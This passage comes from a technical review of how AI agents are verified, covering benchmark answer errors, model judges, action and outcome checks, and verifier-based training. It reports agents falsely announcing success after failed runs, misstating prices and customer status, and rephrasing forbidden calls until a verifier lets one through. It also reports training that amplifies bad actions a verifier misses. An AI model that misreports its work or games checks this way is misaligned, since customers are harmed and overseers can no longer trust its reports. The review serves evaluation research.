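With the original answer, the outcome check wrongly fails the agent that follows the policy and passes the one that breaks it. It also makes a good action verifier look harmful, because blocking the certificate turns a passing run into a failing one. Correcting the answer fixes both errors but lets an agent that does nothing pass.

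Other expected answers were too narrow or broke the policy. In one task, the agent could book a passenger with either no checked bags or three free ones, but the benchmark accepted only the booking without bags. In a retail task, the expected answer exchanged an item for the same item, which the policy forbids.

Cuadron and colleagues also found that 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 retail ones gave too little detail. For example, a customer might ask to pay with "the credit card" when the account has two, and the benchmark would accept only one of them.

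These faults can change which agent looks best. Cuadron and colleagues tested three agents with and without SABER, their safeguard for write actions. Without it, GPT-5 scored lowest of the three on the original airline tasks and highest on the corrected ones. Correcting the tasks raised GPT-5's score by 34 points, about twice the gain from adding SABER on the original tasks. They also note that the faults remained in the airline and retail domains of τ²-Bench when it was released.

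Some of the corrections are disputable. In one task, a customer says someone approved his cancellation by phone. In the original answer, the agent only looks up the booking, while in the corrected one it cancels the booking. Approval by phone is not among the policy's main grounds for cancelling, and an agent that accepts such claims is easy to deceive. Zhang and colleagues counted a similar concession to a customer as a violation when they tested their gate.

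### Scripts that reject good work

A benchmark can contain the right answer and still mark a correct response as wrong. Dong and colleagues audited 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Two language models labelled every run, and two groups of people reviewed 104 of them, including all those on which the models disagreed.

| Benchmark | Failed runs audited | Check was wrong | Task was broken | Unclear |
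|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 |

In all, 23 of the 150 verdicts (15.3%) were wrong, with a 95% confidence interval from 10.4% to 22.0%. In one WebArena run, the agent correctly listed five book recommendations from a forum, but the script rejected its answer. An OSWorld task asked for the battery level on a virtual machine that had no battery data. On AssistantBench, which uses the live web, agents ran into search engines that no longer worked and tests meant to block bots.

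WorkArena had no detected errors, perhaps because a field in a business record leaves less room for interpretation than a written answer. The samples are small, though, and an audit of failed runs can't detect runs wrongly marked as successful.

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) measured how often outcome checks credit failed runs and reject successful ones. Six experts labelled 1,302 runs by four web agents. Against those labels, the benchmarks' own checks had a precision of 83.8%, so about one credited run in six had actually failed. Their recall was 55.9%, so they rejected 44% of the successful runs. For example, one WebArena task was to name the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The checking script rejected an agent's full-sentence answer ending with "Acadia National Park" because it accepted only the name itself.

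Dong and colleagues drew 93 of their 150 runs from this collection, so the two studies are not fully independent.

### Model judges that give too much credit

Lù and colleagues also tested 12 language-model judges on the same runs, and none had a precision above 70%. The best, GPT-4o given a text version of the final page, had a precision of 69.8% and a recall of 83.1%. It identified many more of the successful runs than the hand-written checks did, but about three in ten of the runs it marked as successful had failed.

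The next table shows how these errors affected the agents' measured success rates on WebArena.

| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o as judge | Hand-written checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The judge overestimated every agent, and the scripts underestimated every agent. Both ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, while the experts ranked GPT-4o higher, so a consistent bias in one direction doesn't guarantee a correct ranking.

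Many of the judge's mistakes came from accepting the agent's account of its actions. A user asked for the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened the second product in the first row but described it as the right one, and the judge accepted the description. In another run, the agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then reported success, which the judge repeated. The judge also missed details of the request. When a user asked an agent to buy a box of cereal, the agent only added it to the cart, but the judge counted this as a purchase.

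As a judge, GPT-4o mini was slightly less precise when given both a screenshot and the page's text than when given the screenshot alone. When asked whether an agent had caused unwanted side effects, it was wrong in about 13 of every 14 cases it flagged, so an outcome judge of this kind is a poor substitute for checking risky actions.

Judges have improved since 2025. Rosset and colleagues report that their Universal Verifier wrongly counted 1% to 8% of failed runs as successes on their own set of labelled web runs, compared with at least 22% and 45% for two older judges.

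Precision would be a misleading measure of this progress, because it also rises when agents succeed more often. Assuming about 30% of the AgentRewardBench runs succeeded, the best judge marked about 15% of the failed runs as successful. If the judge had the same error rates but the agent succeeded 85% of the time, the judge's precision would be about 97%.

### The tendency to approve

In *Let's Think in Two Steps*, Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) use the term "agreement bias" for the tendency of model judges to approve flawed work. They tested models from more than 13 families as judges of web, desktop and robot tasks, with more than 28 prompt designs. Some judges detected only half of the failed runs. High recall can hide this bias; for example, one judge with the bias recognised more than 90% of successes.

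Asking a judge several times and taking the majority verdict doesn't solve the problem, because voting reduces random errors but makes consistent ones more likely. If a judge has a 70% chance of approving a particular failed run, the majority of five independent verdicts will approve it about 84% of the time. Andrade and colleagues found that the bias also persisted in models trained to reason at length, which sometimes produced arguments for their wrong verdicts.

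Their remedy is to have the model first describe what a successful run should look like, based on the task and the opening screenshot, and then judge the whole run using that description. For a request to add the cheapest opaque phone case to a cart, the description might include sorting the cases by price. The model would then have a reason to question an agent that took the first case it found.

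This improved the detection of failures by up to 25 percentage points and accuracy by up to 14, possibly because the model sets a standard before it reads the agent's account. Rosset and colleagues found a related problem. When a model wrote its criteria and scored the run in a single response, it tailored the criteria to what the agent had done. They too have the model write the criteria before it sees the run.

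The first step relies on the model's general idea of how to do the task. If the task has an unusual solution or the company has unusual rules, the description could be wrong, and the judge might reject good work.

### Agents that announce success after failing

A customer usually learns the outcome from the agent's last message. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied how often that message is misleading in 9,876 published τ²-Bench runs by agents from eight model families. Of these runs, 1,730 had failed. Advani counted a failed run's closing message as a false announcement of success if it contained a phrase such as "successfully" or "has been cancelled" and did not admit failure.

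By this measure, agents falsely announced success in 45% of failed airline runs and 47% of failed retail runs, but only 3% of failed telecom runs. The customer can check the phone in telecom runs, which may discourage false announcements, but one domain isn't enough to establish the cause. The share also varied by model, from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview.

These figures may include some honest messages. The phrases show that the agent announced a result, and the score of 0 shows that the final state didn't match the reference. An agent might truthfully report one cancellation after overlooking another, or might act correctly on a task whose reference answer is wrong. A person reviewed 200 of the labels and judged 91.5% of them correct, but the review would not necessarily have caught faulty reference answers.

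Advani then tested whether a monitor could distinguish false announcements from real successes. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a monitor gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen false announcement than to a randomly chosen success. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect monitor has an AUROC of 1.

| Monitor | AUROC on τ²-Bench |
|---|---|
| Best of five language-model judges | 0.64 |
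| The same judge with the full task specification | 0.63 |
| Simple text detector, on new tasks | 0.83 |
| Simple text detector, moved between airline and retail | 0.67–0.70 |

The detectors predict failure from counts of words and word pairs, without any information about the database. The judges tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence of success, and the best judge did better when Advani removed that message.

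A similar detector reached 0.95 on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps, using the sequence of software calls instead of the agent's words. Runs that only read data and then reported success were especially suspicious. The test used older models and compared false announcements of success with admitted failures, so the score does not measure how well the detector would separate false announcements from real successes.

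When the τ²-Bench detector flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, it caught 72% of false announcements, and half of its flags were correct. Advani compares the 72% with 13% for the best judge, but the comparison is unfair. The published precision and recall imply that false announcements made up about 7% of the runs in the detector's test and about 45% in the judge's. At 45%, even a perfect judge that flags 10% of all runs can catch only 22% of the false announcements. The detector still has the higher AUROC, which doesn't depend on this share.

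The detector takes about a thousandth of a second per conversation, which is fast enough to screen every one. But it needs labelled runs for training, and when moved between the airline and retail domains, it needed 50 to 100 new examples of each class to reach 0.79 to 0.83. Rewriting honest admissions of failure in a confident style changed the verdicts of both detectors and judges in 20% to 25% of cases. Advani recommends using the detector to choose conversations for human review, and checking the records directly where the stakes are higher.

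### Inspecting the system afterwards

Two research groups each published a verifier called VeriCUA in 2026, and both verifiers check outcomes directly. A screenshot may show an edited document without showing whether the agent saved it, but opening the file does show this.

The verifier in *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) first explores the system to find which applications, folders and databases it contains. It then turns the request into a list of requirements and chooses whether to check each one through the screen or with code. It can use the agent's own report to decide where to look, but not as evidence that a requirement has been met. On a live system, it needs evidence from a stored file, database or setting to accept a requirement as met, and two separate checks to reject one. If it can't decide, it abstains.

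The researchers compared it with a model judge that saw only the run and with a script that a model wrote for each task. All three used the same Gemini model. In the table, "false credit" is the share of failed runs that the verifier passed. An abstention counts as a failure verdict.

| Environment | Verifier | Precision | Recall | False credit | Runs decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone) | Model judge | 79.3% | 69.7% | 15.4% | 100% |
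| | Generated script | 77.8% | 84.8% | 16.9% | 100% |
| | VeriCUA | 90.6% | 87.9% | 7.7% | 82% |
| OSWorld (desktop) | Model judge | 68.2% | 75.0% | 27.9% | 100% |
| | Generated script | 70.6% | 78.1% | 25.9% | 100% |
| | VeriCUA | 80.3% | 71.3% | 13.9% | 78% |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | Model judge | 42.9% | 60.0% | 24.8% | 100% |
| | Generated script | 50.9% | 72.5% | 21.7% | 100% |
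| | VeriCUA | 77.4% | 60.0% | 5.4% | 70% |

VeriCUA gave much less false credit in every environment and rejected about 80% of the agents' false reports of completion. The generated scripts did badly on ScienceBoard partly because the model wrote them without first looking at the system, so some searched in the wrong place.

Some of the advantage comes from abstaining, since an undecided run can't receive false credit. A company would have to send the undecided runs, 18% to 30% of the total, to a person or treat them as failures. False credit was also measured against the verdicts of the benchmarks' own scripts. Dong and colleagues found that OSWorld's scripts had wrongly rejected 8 of 57 runs, so some of the OSWorld runs that VeriCUA seemed to credit falsely may have succeeded.

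Wang, Lu and colleagues (*VeriCUA*, 2026) trained a small model to decide what to check and when to stop, while a second model carries out the checks on the screen. In one example, the task was to add notes to every slide in a presentation, so a single slide without notes was enough to prove failure. The trained model searched for such a slide and stopped when it found one. GPT-5.4 issued a request to compare every slide and never reached a verdict.

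Across desktop, phone and web tasks, the trained model agreed with the benchmarks' verdicts 74.1% of the time on average. Untrained models in the same role, from one with 4 billion parameters to GPT-5.4, agreed 68% to 70% of the time. On desktop tasks, the trained model and GPT-5.4 had almost the same agreement rate, at 82.0% and 81.9%, and on web tasks the trained model reached only 62.8%. Without inspection, the trained model's agreement on desktop tasks fell from 82.0% to 74.1%.

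Inspecting a finished run can also change the evidence. Clicking through an application may close a dialog or disturb unsaved work, so Wang and colleagues could use each finished run for only one inspection during training. Sun and colleagues let their verifier run only approved read operations on a live machine, and they compare stored data before and after each check.

The phone tests also gave the verifier full administrator access, so it could read all the data that the benchmark's own script could. An airline could give a verifier similar access to its reservation database, but a customer whose agent books through the airline's website would usually have to rely on what the site displays.

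## Action checks and outcome checks on the same runs

A check of the final state shows only where a run ended, even with full access to a company's records. Four research groups have scored runs both on the final state and on what the agent did and said along the way, and the two scores often disagree. They may disagree because the agent reached a good result by luck or a bad one through no fault of its own, because the second score applies a different standard, or because one of the checks is wrong. The published percentages mix these cases together, so interpreting each one requires knowing what it counts.

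### Successful runs that contain a violation

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, had GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 attempt τ-bench's airline and retail tasks four times each. The benchmark's own check scored the result. GPT-5 then acted as a judge. It received the policy, the expected solution and the full transcript, and decided whether the run met six conditions:

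- Policy compliance: the agent's actions and decisions follow the policy.
- Policy faithfulness: what the agent tells the customer about the policy is true.
- Execution consistency: the agent's claims about what it has done match its tool calls.
- Data faithfulness: the prices, dates and other details it reports match the tool results.
- Intent adherence: it respects the customer's stated wishes.
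- Question fulfilment: it answers every direct question or explains why it can't.

Each condition counts as 1 or 0, and the stricter score multiplies the benchmark's score, U, by all six:

U′ = U × I_compliance × I_policy × I_execution × I_data × I_intent × I_question

A successful run that violates one condition therefore counts as a failure. In the table, the first figure in each pair is the benchmark's score, and the second counts only the successes that met all six conditions.

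| Agent | Retail success | Airline success | Retail pass^4 | Airline pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% → 58% | 60% → 44% | 58% → 24% | 44% → 18% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% → 27% | 48% → 30% | 31% → 4% | 28% → 6% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% → 16% | 40% → 9% | 46% → 3% | 18% → 2% |

Depending on the agent and the domain, 27% to 78% of the runs the benchmark counted as successes contained at least one violation. In retail, Mistral did better than Kimi on the benchmark's score but worse on the stricter score that counts violations.

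These shares overstate how often an agent took a bad action, because only policy compliance is mainly about actions. Most of the other conditions concern what the agent said. In one Kimi run, a customer wanted to move his trip to the next day, and the agent booked the right flights but told him three times that the second one left at 5 p.m., when the search results gave 11 p.m. The agent also took a bad action in this run. When the software rejected the customer's request for his refund as a certificate, the agent switched to a gift card without asking him. The reference solution used the gift card too, so the databases matched.

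Cao and colleagues manually reviewed all 131 flagged successes in the airline domain and counted each kind of violation. The totals in the second column can be calculated from the published success rates.

| Agent | Successful airline runs | With any violation | With a policy-compliance violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | About 120 | 32 | 13 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | About 96 | 36 | 14 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | About 80 | 63 | 23 |

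Across the three agents, about 44% of the successful runs contained some violation, but only about 17% contained a policy violation. Some of those cases were serious. In one, Mistral told a customer, Omar Rossi, that upgrading his cabin would cost $69, and he agreed. Mistral then made the change, which cost him $209.

Even the 17% figure includes unnecessary transfers to human staff and offers that the agent never carried out, such as a $100 certificate for a customer who didn't qualify. It may also include faults in the benchmark. In two Mistral runs, the reviewers recorded a forbidden cancellation and a forbidden change of destination, yet both runs scored 1. If those changes reached the database, the benchmark's expected answer must have contained them too.

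Most of the errors the judge reported were real. People confirmed 134 of 150 randomly chosen ones (89%) and 124 of the 131 flagged airline successes (95%). But both reviews covered only errors the judge had reported, so they don't show how many it missed.

The human reviewers also made some doubtful decisions. On one task, they accepted GPT-5's statement that customers can't add insurance after booking but recorded the same statement by Mistral as an invented rule. In four of the Mistral runs listed under execution consistency, the agent had no chance to act because the simulated customer ended the conversation too early.

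The review did find errors that a database comparison and a gate on write actions would both miss. In one run, a customer named Mei Brown falsely claimed to be a Gold member. GPT-5 looked up her profile, which listed her as a regular member, but then transferred her to a human colleague with a note that described her as Gold. The database didn't change, so the run scored 1. A colleague who trusted the note might have paid her compensation she wasn't entitled to.

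### AgentPex and a rule about message format

The share of successful runs that contain a violation also depends on which rules count. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes AgentPex, a program that uses a language model to extract rules from an agent's prompt and tool descriptions. For one airline run, it extracted 68 rules about the agent's messages and behaviour and 36 about the order of its steps. AgentPex also predicts a plan for the task. Several evaluators, most of them prompted language models, then score the run against the rules and the plan.

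Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, achieved a perfect outcome score in 58 of 140 runs on τ²-Bench. AgentPex found at least one violation in 48 of those 58 runs (83%).

The most common violation was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which the benchmark's policy forbids. Sharma and colleagues report it in "449 out of 723 instances" but don't explain what the 723 are. The count covers all 140 Claude runs, including failed ones, so it doesn't show what share of the violations in successful runs were of this kind.

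This violation occurred in 128 of the 140 runs, according to another published count. Even if the 12 runs without it were all among the 58 perfect runs, the other 46 perfect runs must have contained it. This rule alone would therefore have been enough to flag at least 46 of the 48 flagged successes.

Breaking the rule may not affect the customer, so the 83% is a poor measure of how often a successful run contained something worth blocking. It also reflects the habits of one model. GPT-4.1 broke the same rule 29 times and o4-mini never did. However, o4-mini changed customers' accounts without authenticating them seven times, which is far more serious than sending badly timed messages.

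In the researchers' main example, a customer has mistakenly booked several flights on the same days and asks the agent to cancel two of the bookings. The agent does so and gets a perfect outcome score, but AgentPex gives the run 85 out of 100. It flags four remarks as subjective or too polite, including one that her itinerary "now makes more sense". It also flags four messages that accompanied tool calls, and the agent's failure to reread the bookings after cancelling them, a step required by AgentPex's predicted plan. Rereading is a sensible precaution, but skipping it departs from a reference solution and doesn't necessarily break the airline's policy.

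AgentPex can also count one mistake several times, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge. If the model places the same instruction in two groups of rules, two evaluators may deduct points for the same violation, and a single invented value can cause failures under arguments, plan and final state.

Compliance with the extracted rules is somewhat correlated with success. On the rules about messages and behaviour, failed runs scored 56.9 on average and successful ones 70.2. As a predictor of failure, this score had an AUROC of 0.68, and a cutoff of 65 points flagged 48% of the failed runs. That is too weak to replace an outcome check, but a weak signal can still be useful alongside another one. In the best-of-eight test, for example, adding step labels to predicted outcomes improved on predicted outcomes alone.

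### Skipped lookups

A narrower measure checks only whether the agent looked up the facts it needed, which avoids disputes about tone and formatting. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) applies it to runs that left the database in the correct state. An agent would fail this check if, for example, it took a customer's word that she booked this morning and canceled her reservation without opening it.

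The method uses the guard code that ToolGuard generates from the policy, but it runs the code after the conversation instead of blocking anything:

1. It finds a write action in the finished run.
2. It runs the guard code for that action with the same arguments.
3. When the guard code requests a record, the method searches the earlier tool calls for that record or for another result with the same information.
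4. If it finds neither, it counts the write action as a near miss.

A customer's own statement doesn't count as a lookup.

The researchers tested six agents on the corrected airline tasks, with 200 runs each. The share of runs with near misses ranged from 8% for Qwen2.5-72b to 17% for GPT5-chat. GPT5-chat had 17 successful runs with a near miss, out of 98 runs with a write action. The 98 count failed runs as well as successful ones, so if any of them failed, the share among successful runs with a write action is higher.

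A later audit in *PolicyGuide* counted individual write actions in successful runs. An unguarded agent had skipped at least one required lookup before 25.4% of these actions in the airline domain and 47.6% in retail. Adding PolicyGuard didn't help (32.5% and 47.3%), while PolicyGuide's step-by-step guidance reduced the shares to 15.6% and 34.7%. These figures aren't comparable with percentages of runs, because one run can contain several write actions.

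The measured rate also depends on which model writes the search program. One of the researchers labelled about 400 runs by two agents and found near misses in 7% of each agent's runs. A search program written by Claude Sonnet 4 matched all of these labels. One written by GPT-5.1-Codex found every near miss but raised so many false alarms that it would have put the rates at 17% and 20%. Errors in ToolGuard's own code would also distort the count.

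Some skipped lookups are riskier than others. Agents most often skipped checking a flight's status, which uses a tool that Rabinovich and colleagues had added to the benchmark. Agents also changed flights without checking that the payment method was still in the customer's profile, but the airline's software would reject an invalid card. The software would not reject an invalid cancellation, so cancelling without checking the booking date is more dangerous.

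A lookup also doesn't guarantee that the agent will use the result. GPT-5 looked up Mei Brown's membership and still described it wrongly, so this measure would have missed the error. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a test of how well agents follow long workplace handbooks, found that agents in failed runs often ran a required check and then acted against its result. In one case, Claude Opus 4.8 looked up five people's profiles to find out the role of someone who had posted a message, then made the wrong decision even though it had retrieved every fact it needed.

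*CHI-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on healthcare administration, measured the share of relevant policies that agents opened. It averaged 27.6% in successful runs and 29.5% in failed ones. The researchers attribute the lack of a clear difference to the mix of tasks, since failures were concentrated in tasks where the reference identifies policies by codes that agents rarely reproduce. They also found that failures to follow policy tended to occur when agents had read little of it, while errors of clinical reasoning tended to occur when agents had read the policy but misapplied it. A check for missing lookups could therefore help with the first kind of failure but not much with the second.

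### The Universal Verifier's two scores

On τ-bench, these studies looked for faults behind good results. Rosset and colleagues, who score conduct separately from the result, also looked for good conduct behind failed runs. Their Universal Verifier gives each web run a process score from 0 to 1 and a yes-or-no verdict on the outcome. It works in ten steps:

1. Write a list of separate criteria from the request alone, each worth a certain number of points.
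2. Rate how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion.
3. Select the most relevant screenshots for each criterion.
4. Extract the evidence from them.
5. Use the evidence to settle which conditional criteria apply. For example, "buy non-organic blueberries" applies only if organic ones are unavailable.
6. Compare the assumptions behind the list with what the screenshots show.
7. Score the criteria again, with screenshots taking precedence over the agent's own account.
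8. Look for side effects that the user didn't request, deduct points for them and calculate the process score.
9. Decide whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.
10. Find and classify each point at which the run went wrong.

The process score is the number of points earned divided by the number available:

r_process = (sum of points earned) / (sum of maximum points)

Both sums cover only the criteria that apply. In comparisons with human labels, a score of 0.8 or more counts as good conduct. The method needed 65 model calls for a typical run with 47 screenshots and three criteria.

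An agent blocked by a login wall fails the outcome check but can still get full process credit. An agent that adds an unrequested item to the cart fails the outcome check and also loses some process points. In one run, a user asked only for a comparison of shipping options for a car part, and the agent put the part in the cart.

Rosset and colleagues scored runs by two agents on three web benchmarks. In all six pairings of agent and benchmark, more runs passed on process than on outcome, by 8 to 24 percentage points. Obstacles outside the agent's control are one reason. The 0.8 threshold for passing on process is probably another, because a run can lose only a few points for a mistake that ruins the result and still pass.

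The researchers compared the verifier with human labels on two sets of runs, all by a small web agent called Fara-7B. Their own experts labelled 140 runs, and annotators managed by the company Browserbase labelled 106.

| | Internal set | Browserbase set |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome: failed runs passed (false credit) | 1% | 8% |
| Outcome: successful runs rejected (wrongful failure) | 32% | 31% |
| Outcome: kappa with human labels | 0.64 | 0.58 |
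| Process: runs with poor conduct passed | 4% | 20% |
| Process: runs with good conduct rejected | 24% | 29% |
| Process: kappa with human labels | 0.59 | 0.43 |

The outcome verdict rarely gives false credit, but it rejects almost a third of successful runs. It might suit a company that wants to be sure a job is done, but it would underestimate how often an agent succeeds. The process score gave more false credit on both sets.

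A more capable model can make a verifier stricter without making it much more accurate. WebVoyager, an older outcome judge, gave false credit to 45% of the failed runs in the internal set when it used GPT-4o. With GPT-5.2, the model the Universal Verifier uses, that rate fell to 10%, but wrongful failures rose from 24% to 44%. Its kappa was 0.43, well below the Universal Verifier's 0.64, so the verifier's design seems to matter as well as the model.

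### How well people agree

Rosset and colleagues found that people agreed less often about an agent's conduct than about its outcomes, which suggests that conduct is not generally easier to judge. Two annotators labelled each Browserbase run, first on their own and then after reading the verifier's verdict and reasons. The table shows how often they agreed with each other on 103 runs.

| Question | On their own | After reading the verifier's reasons |
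|---|---|---|
| Did the task succeed? | 79.6% (kappa 0.57) | 82.5% (kappa 0.53) |
| Was the agent's conduct good? | 72.8% (kappa 0.45) | 72.8% (kappa 0.40) |
| Did its conduct score at least 0.8? | 68.9% (kappa 0.36) | – |

The annotators agreed less about conduct than about outcomes on every measure. In the second stage, they agreed more often about outcomes, but kappa fell because they labelled more runs as failures, which raised the agreement expected by chance from about 53% to about 63%.

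The verifier's reasons led annotators to change 34 of their individual outcome verdicts, 31 of them from success to failure in line with the verifier. The Browserbase results in the earlier table use these second-stage labels. The verifier's kappa for outcomes was only 0.39 against the labels people gave on their own, and it rejected 62% of the runs that people had counted as successes. The claim that the verifier agrees with people as well as they agree with each other therefore depends on labels that it influenced.

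Some of the changes were clearly improvements. In one task, the agent had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several requirements. An annotator initially gave it credit because it applied the right filters, but the verifier identified a cheaper car in the same results. The first-stage labels are therefore not a perfect standard either. Standards for outcomes also vary between research groups. An expert on the verifier's team reviewed 30 runs that AgentRewardBench's annotators had labelled as successes and counted eight as failures.

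The lower agreement about conduct is evidence against the simple claim that checking the process is easier than checking the result. It is less informative about single actions, because the process score covers a whole run, judged against a list of criteria, and can't be used to approve or block one click. Annotators must weigh many things together to decide whether an agent made enough effort and how many points to deduct for a mistake. Whether Mia Li agreed before the agent cancelled her booking is a much narrower question.

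Fan and colleagues' experts, who labelled single steps, agreed more closely (kappa 0.767), but they worked from suggested labels and judged different tasks. No study described here made the comparison that would settle the question, in which the same people judge both single actions and outcomes on the same runs under equal conditions.

### Four combinations of actions and outcomes

Good actions can lead to a bad outcome even without an external obstacle. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes workflows in which every step passes its own check but the workflow as a whole breaks the policy. In a "cumulative sum violation", for example, an agent might issue several compensation certificates that are each within the limit but together exceed it. A verifier needs a record of earlier actions to catch this, as it does for a leak that spans several calls. An outcome check could add up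 the certificates afterwards.

Some faults escape both a gate on write actions and a comparison of databases. A customer named Liam Khan wanted business-class seats for three passengers, for less than $1,000 extra. Mistral told him the new total would be $1,197, but that was the price for one passenger, and the real total was $3,591. He accepted, and the conversation ended before the agent called a tool. There was no write action to block, and the unchanged database matched the goal state, so the run scored 1. Only a check of the agent's messages would have caught the false price.

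An outcome check also needs a correct expected answer. A customer named Sophia Taylor asked GPT-5 for three things that the policy forbids. The agent refused all three and offered her a new booking, which the policy allows. She accepted and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent couldn't make the booking, and the run scored 1. According to Cao and colleagues, the run would have scored 0 if the agent had made the booking, because the expected answer didn't include one.

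The table applies when the expected answer is correct and the action verifier has access to the records and the conversation as it checks each write action.

| Actions | Outcome | Example | Action verifier | Outcome check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Mia Li's agent opens her booking, gets her consent, cancels within 24 hours and books the new flight. | Should pass every action; a flag would be a false alarm. | Should pass the run; a rejection would be a wrongful failure. |
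| Bad | Good | Omar Rossi agrees to pay $69 for an upgrade and the agent charges him $209, but the final booking matches the goal state. | Catches it if it compares the real cost with the price he accepted. | Misses it if it compares only the databases. |
| Good | Bad | A web agent finds the right product, but a login wall prevents it from adding the product to the cart. | Finds nothing to flag. | Catches the failure, but not necessarily the reason for it. |
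| Bad | Bad | The agent changes the flights on Mia Li's basic-economy booking. | Catches it before the booking changes. | Catches it after the booking has changed. |

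## Choosing actions and training agents with a verifier's verdicts

Most of the error rates so far come from agent actions that the verifier did not influence. These rates can get worse once the verifier's verdicts decide which action an agent takes or which behaviour training rewards, because both uses favour actions that the verifier scores highly, including bad actions that it wrongly scores highly.

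Suppose a verifier misses 10% of forbidden calls, independently each time. At 18:30, the policy no longer allows Mia Li's agent to cancel her booking. If the agent proposes the cancellation once and gives up when blocked, the call gets through 10% of the time. If it rephrases the call after each refusal and makes up to five attempts, one gets through 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41% of the time, about four times as often, even though the verifier is just as accurate on each call.

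Training on a verifier's verdicts also changes which actions the agent proposes. If one kind of bad action always passes, training makes it more common, and the verifier's miss rate rises. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, cites a process reward model that lost accuracy as training went on. It also cites a verifier for which the share of wrong answers caught fell from 68% to 17% as the models producing the answers got stronger.

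### Scoring actions before choosing one

Dihan, Hashem and colleagues (2025), in *WebOperator*, describe a web agent that scores several actions before carrying out any of them. Some earlier search agents carried out each action and scored the resulting page, which works only in a simulator or when the agent can undo what it did. WebOperator works as follows:

1. GPT-4o proposes up to three actions for the current page, using prompts with different amounts of history and different examples.
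2. The system rejects actions that would fail, such as a click on a disabled button.
3. GPT-4o scores the remaining actions with Web-Shepherd's checklist method.
4. The system merges equivalent actions and adds their scores together.
5. It adds the results to a short list of untried actions, some of them from earlier pages, and picks one according to its score and its type.
6. If the chosen action belongs to an earlier page, the system first retraces the route in a second browser tab to check that the page is still the same.

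Merging equivalent proposals and adding their scores can change which action ranks first. If three proposals score 0.4, 0.5 and 0.4, and the first and third are equivalent, their combined 0.8 beats the second's 0.5. Like a vote, this favors actions that the model proposes more often, including mistakes it tends to repeat.

Suppose Mia Li's agent is choosing between changing her flights directly and cancelling the booking to rebook. As with Web-Shepherd, the score may not reflect the airline's rules, so the forbidden change might score 0.6 and the cancellation 0.5. The agent would then attempt the change because of a single scoring error, with no later comparisons to average it out. WebOperator can go back from a wrong page but can't reverse a change to stored data. After such a change, it discards every earlier page and starts a new search from the current one.

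The system tries to postpone these changes by treating most button clicks, and any press of the Enter key, as potentially destructive. After an action, it checks the type of request the browser sent to judge whether stored data probably changed. Only about 37% of the flagged actions met this second test, so the first rule is cautious but flags many actions that probably change nothing.

On 155 WebArena tasks, an agent that proposed one action at a time and rejected invalid ones solved 83. An agent that generated several actions per step solved 82, or 85 with merging and more varied prompts. Letting the agent return to earlier pages reduced the total to 80. The largest gain came from adding rules about when to choose each type of action, which limited how the agent used the scores and raised the total to 91. Adding the second browser tab raised it to 93. Dihan and colleagues acknowledge that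 the system still depends on the accuracy of the scoring model.

### Adding step scores to the reward

A verifier can also supply rewards for training. In a common method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the agent attempts each task several times. If oᵢ is the outcome score of attempt i, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (oᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Training makes the actions in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely. Every action in an attempt gets the same advantage, so a sensible lookup in a failed run counts as a mistake. Step scores can correct this:

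Aᵢ,ₜ = Aᵢ(outcome) + λ × Aᵢ,ₜ(step)

The second term is the score of step t, standardised in a similar way against the scores of other steps, and λ sets its weight.

Suppose λ is 0.5 and two of four attempts succeed, so the outcome advantage is +1 for each success and −1 for each failure. In a failed attempt, a useful lookup with a step advantage of +1 gets a combined advantage of −1 + 0.5 = −0.5, while a forbidden change with a step advantage of −2 gets −1 − 1 = −2. The lookup still becomes less likely, but by much less than the forbidden change. Any step with a step advantage above +2 would become more likely even though the attempt failed.

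Shang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents*, used this formula with a weight of 0.5 to train an agent on three desktop applications. Their judge divides a finished run into subgoals, scores each action and each subgoal, and multiplies the two scores. The average success rate was 22.6% before training, 30.4% after training on outcomes alone and 34.5% with step scores added.

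On a separate set of labelled runs, only 31% of the steps the judge flagged were errors, and it found 57% of all the errors. If it were used to block actions, most of the actions it blocked would be correct, but its scores still seem to have helped in training. The test covered the same three applications as the training, so it gives little evidence about unfamiliar software.

### PRO-CUA and tolerance of noise

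*PRO-CUA* trains an agent on step scores alone. The current agent first attempts 256 web tasks, and the system records every page it reaches. For each recorded page, the agent then proposes several actions without carrying them out. A judge sees the task, the earlier actions and a screenshot with the proposed click's target marked, and scores each action 1 or 0. GRPO compares the actions proposed for the same page. This cycle repeats ten times.

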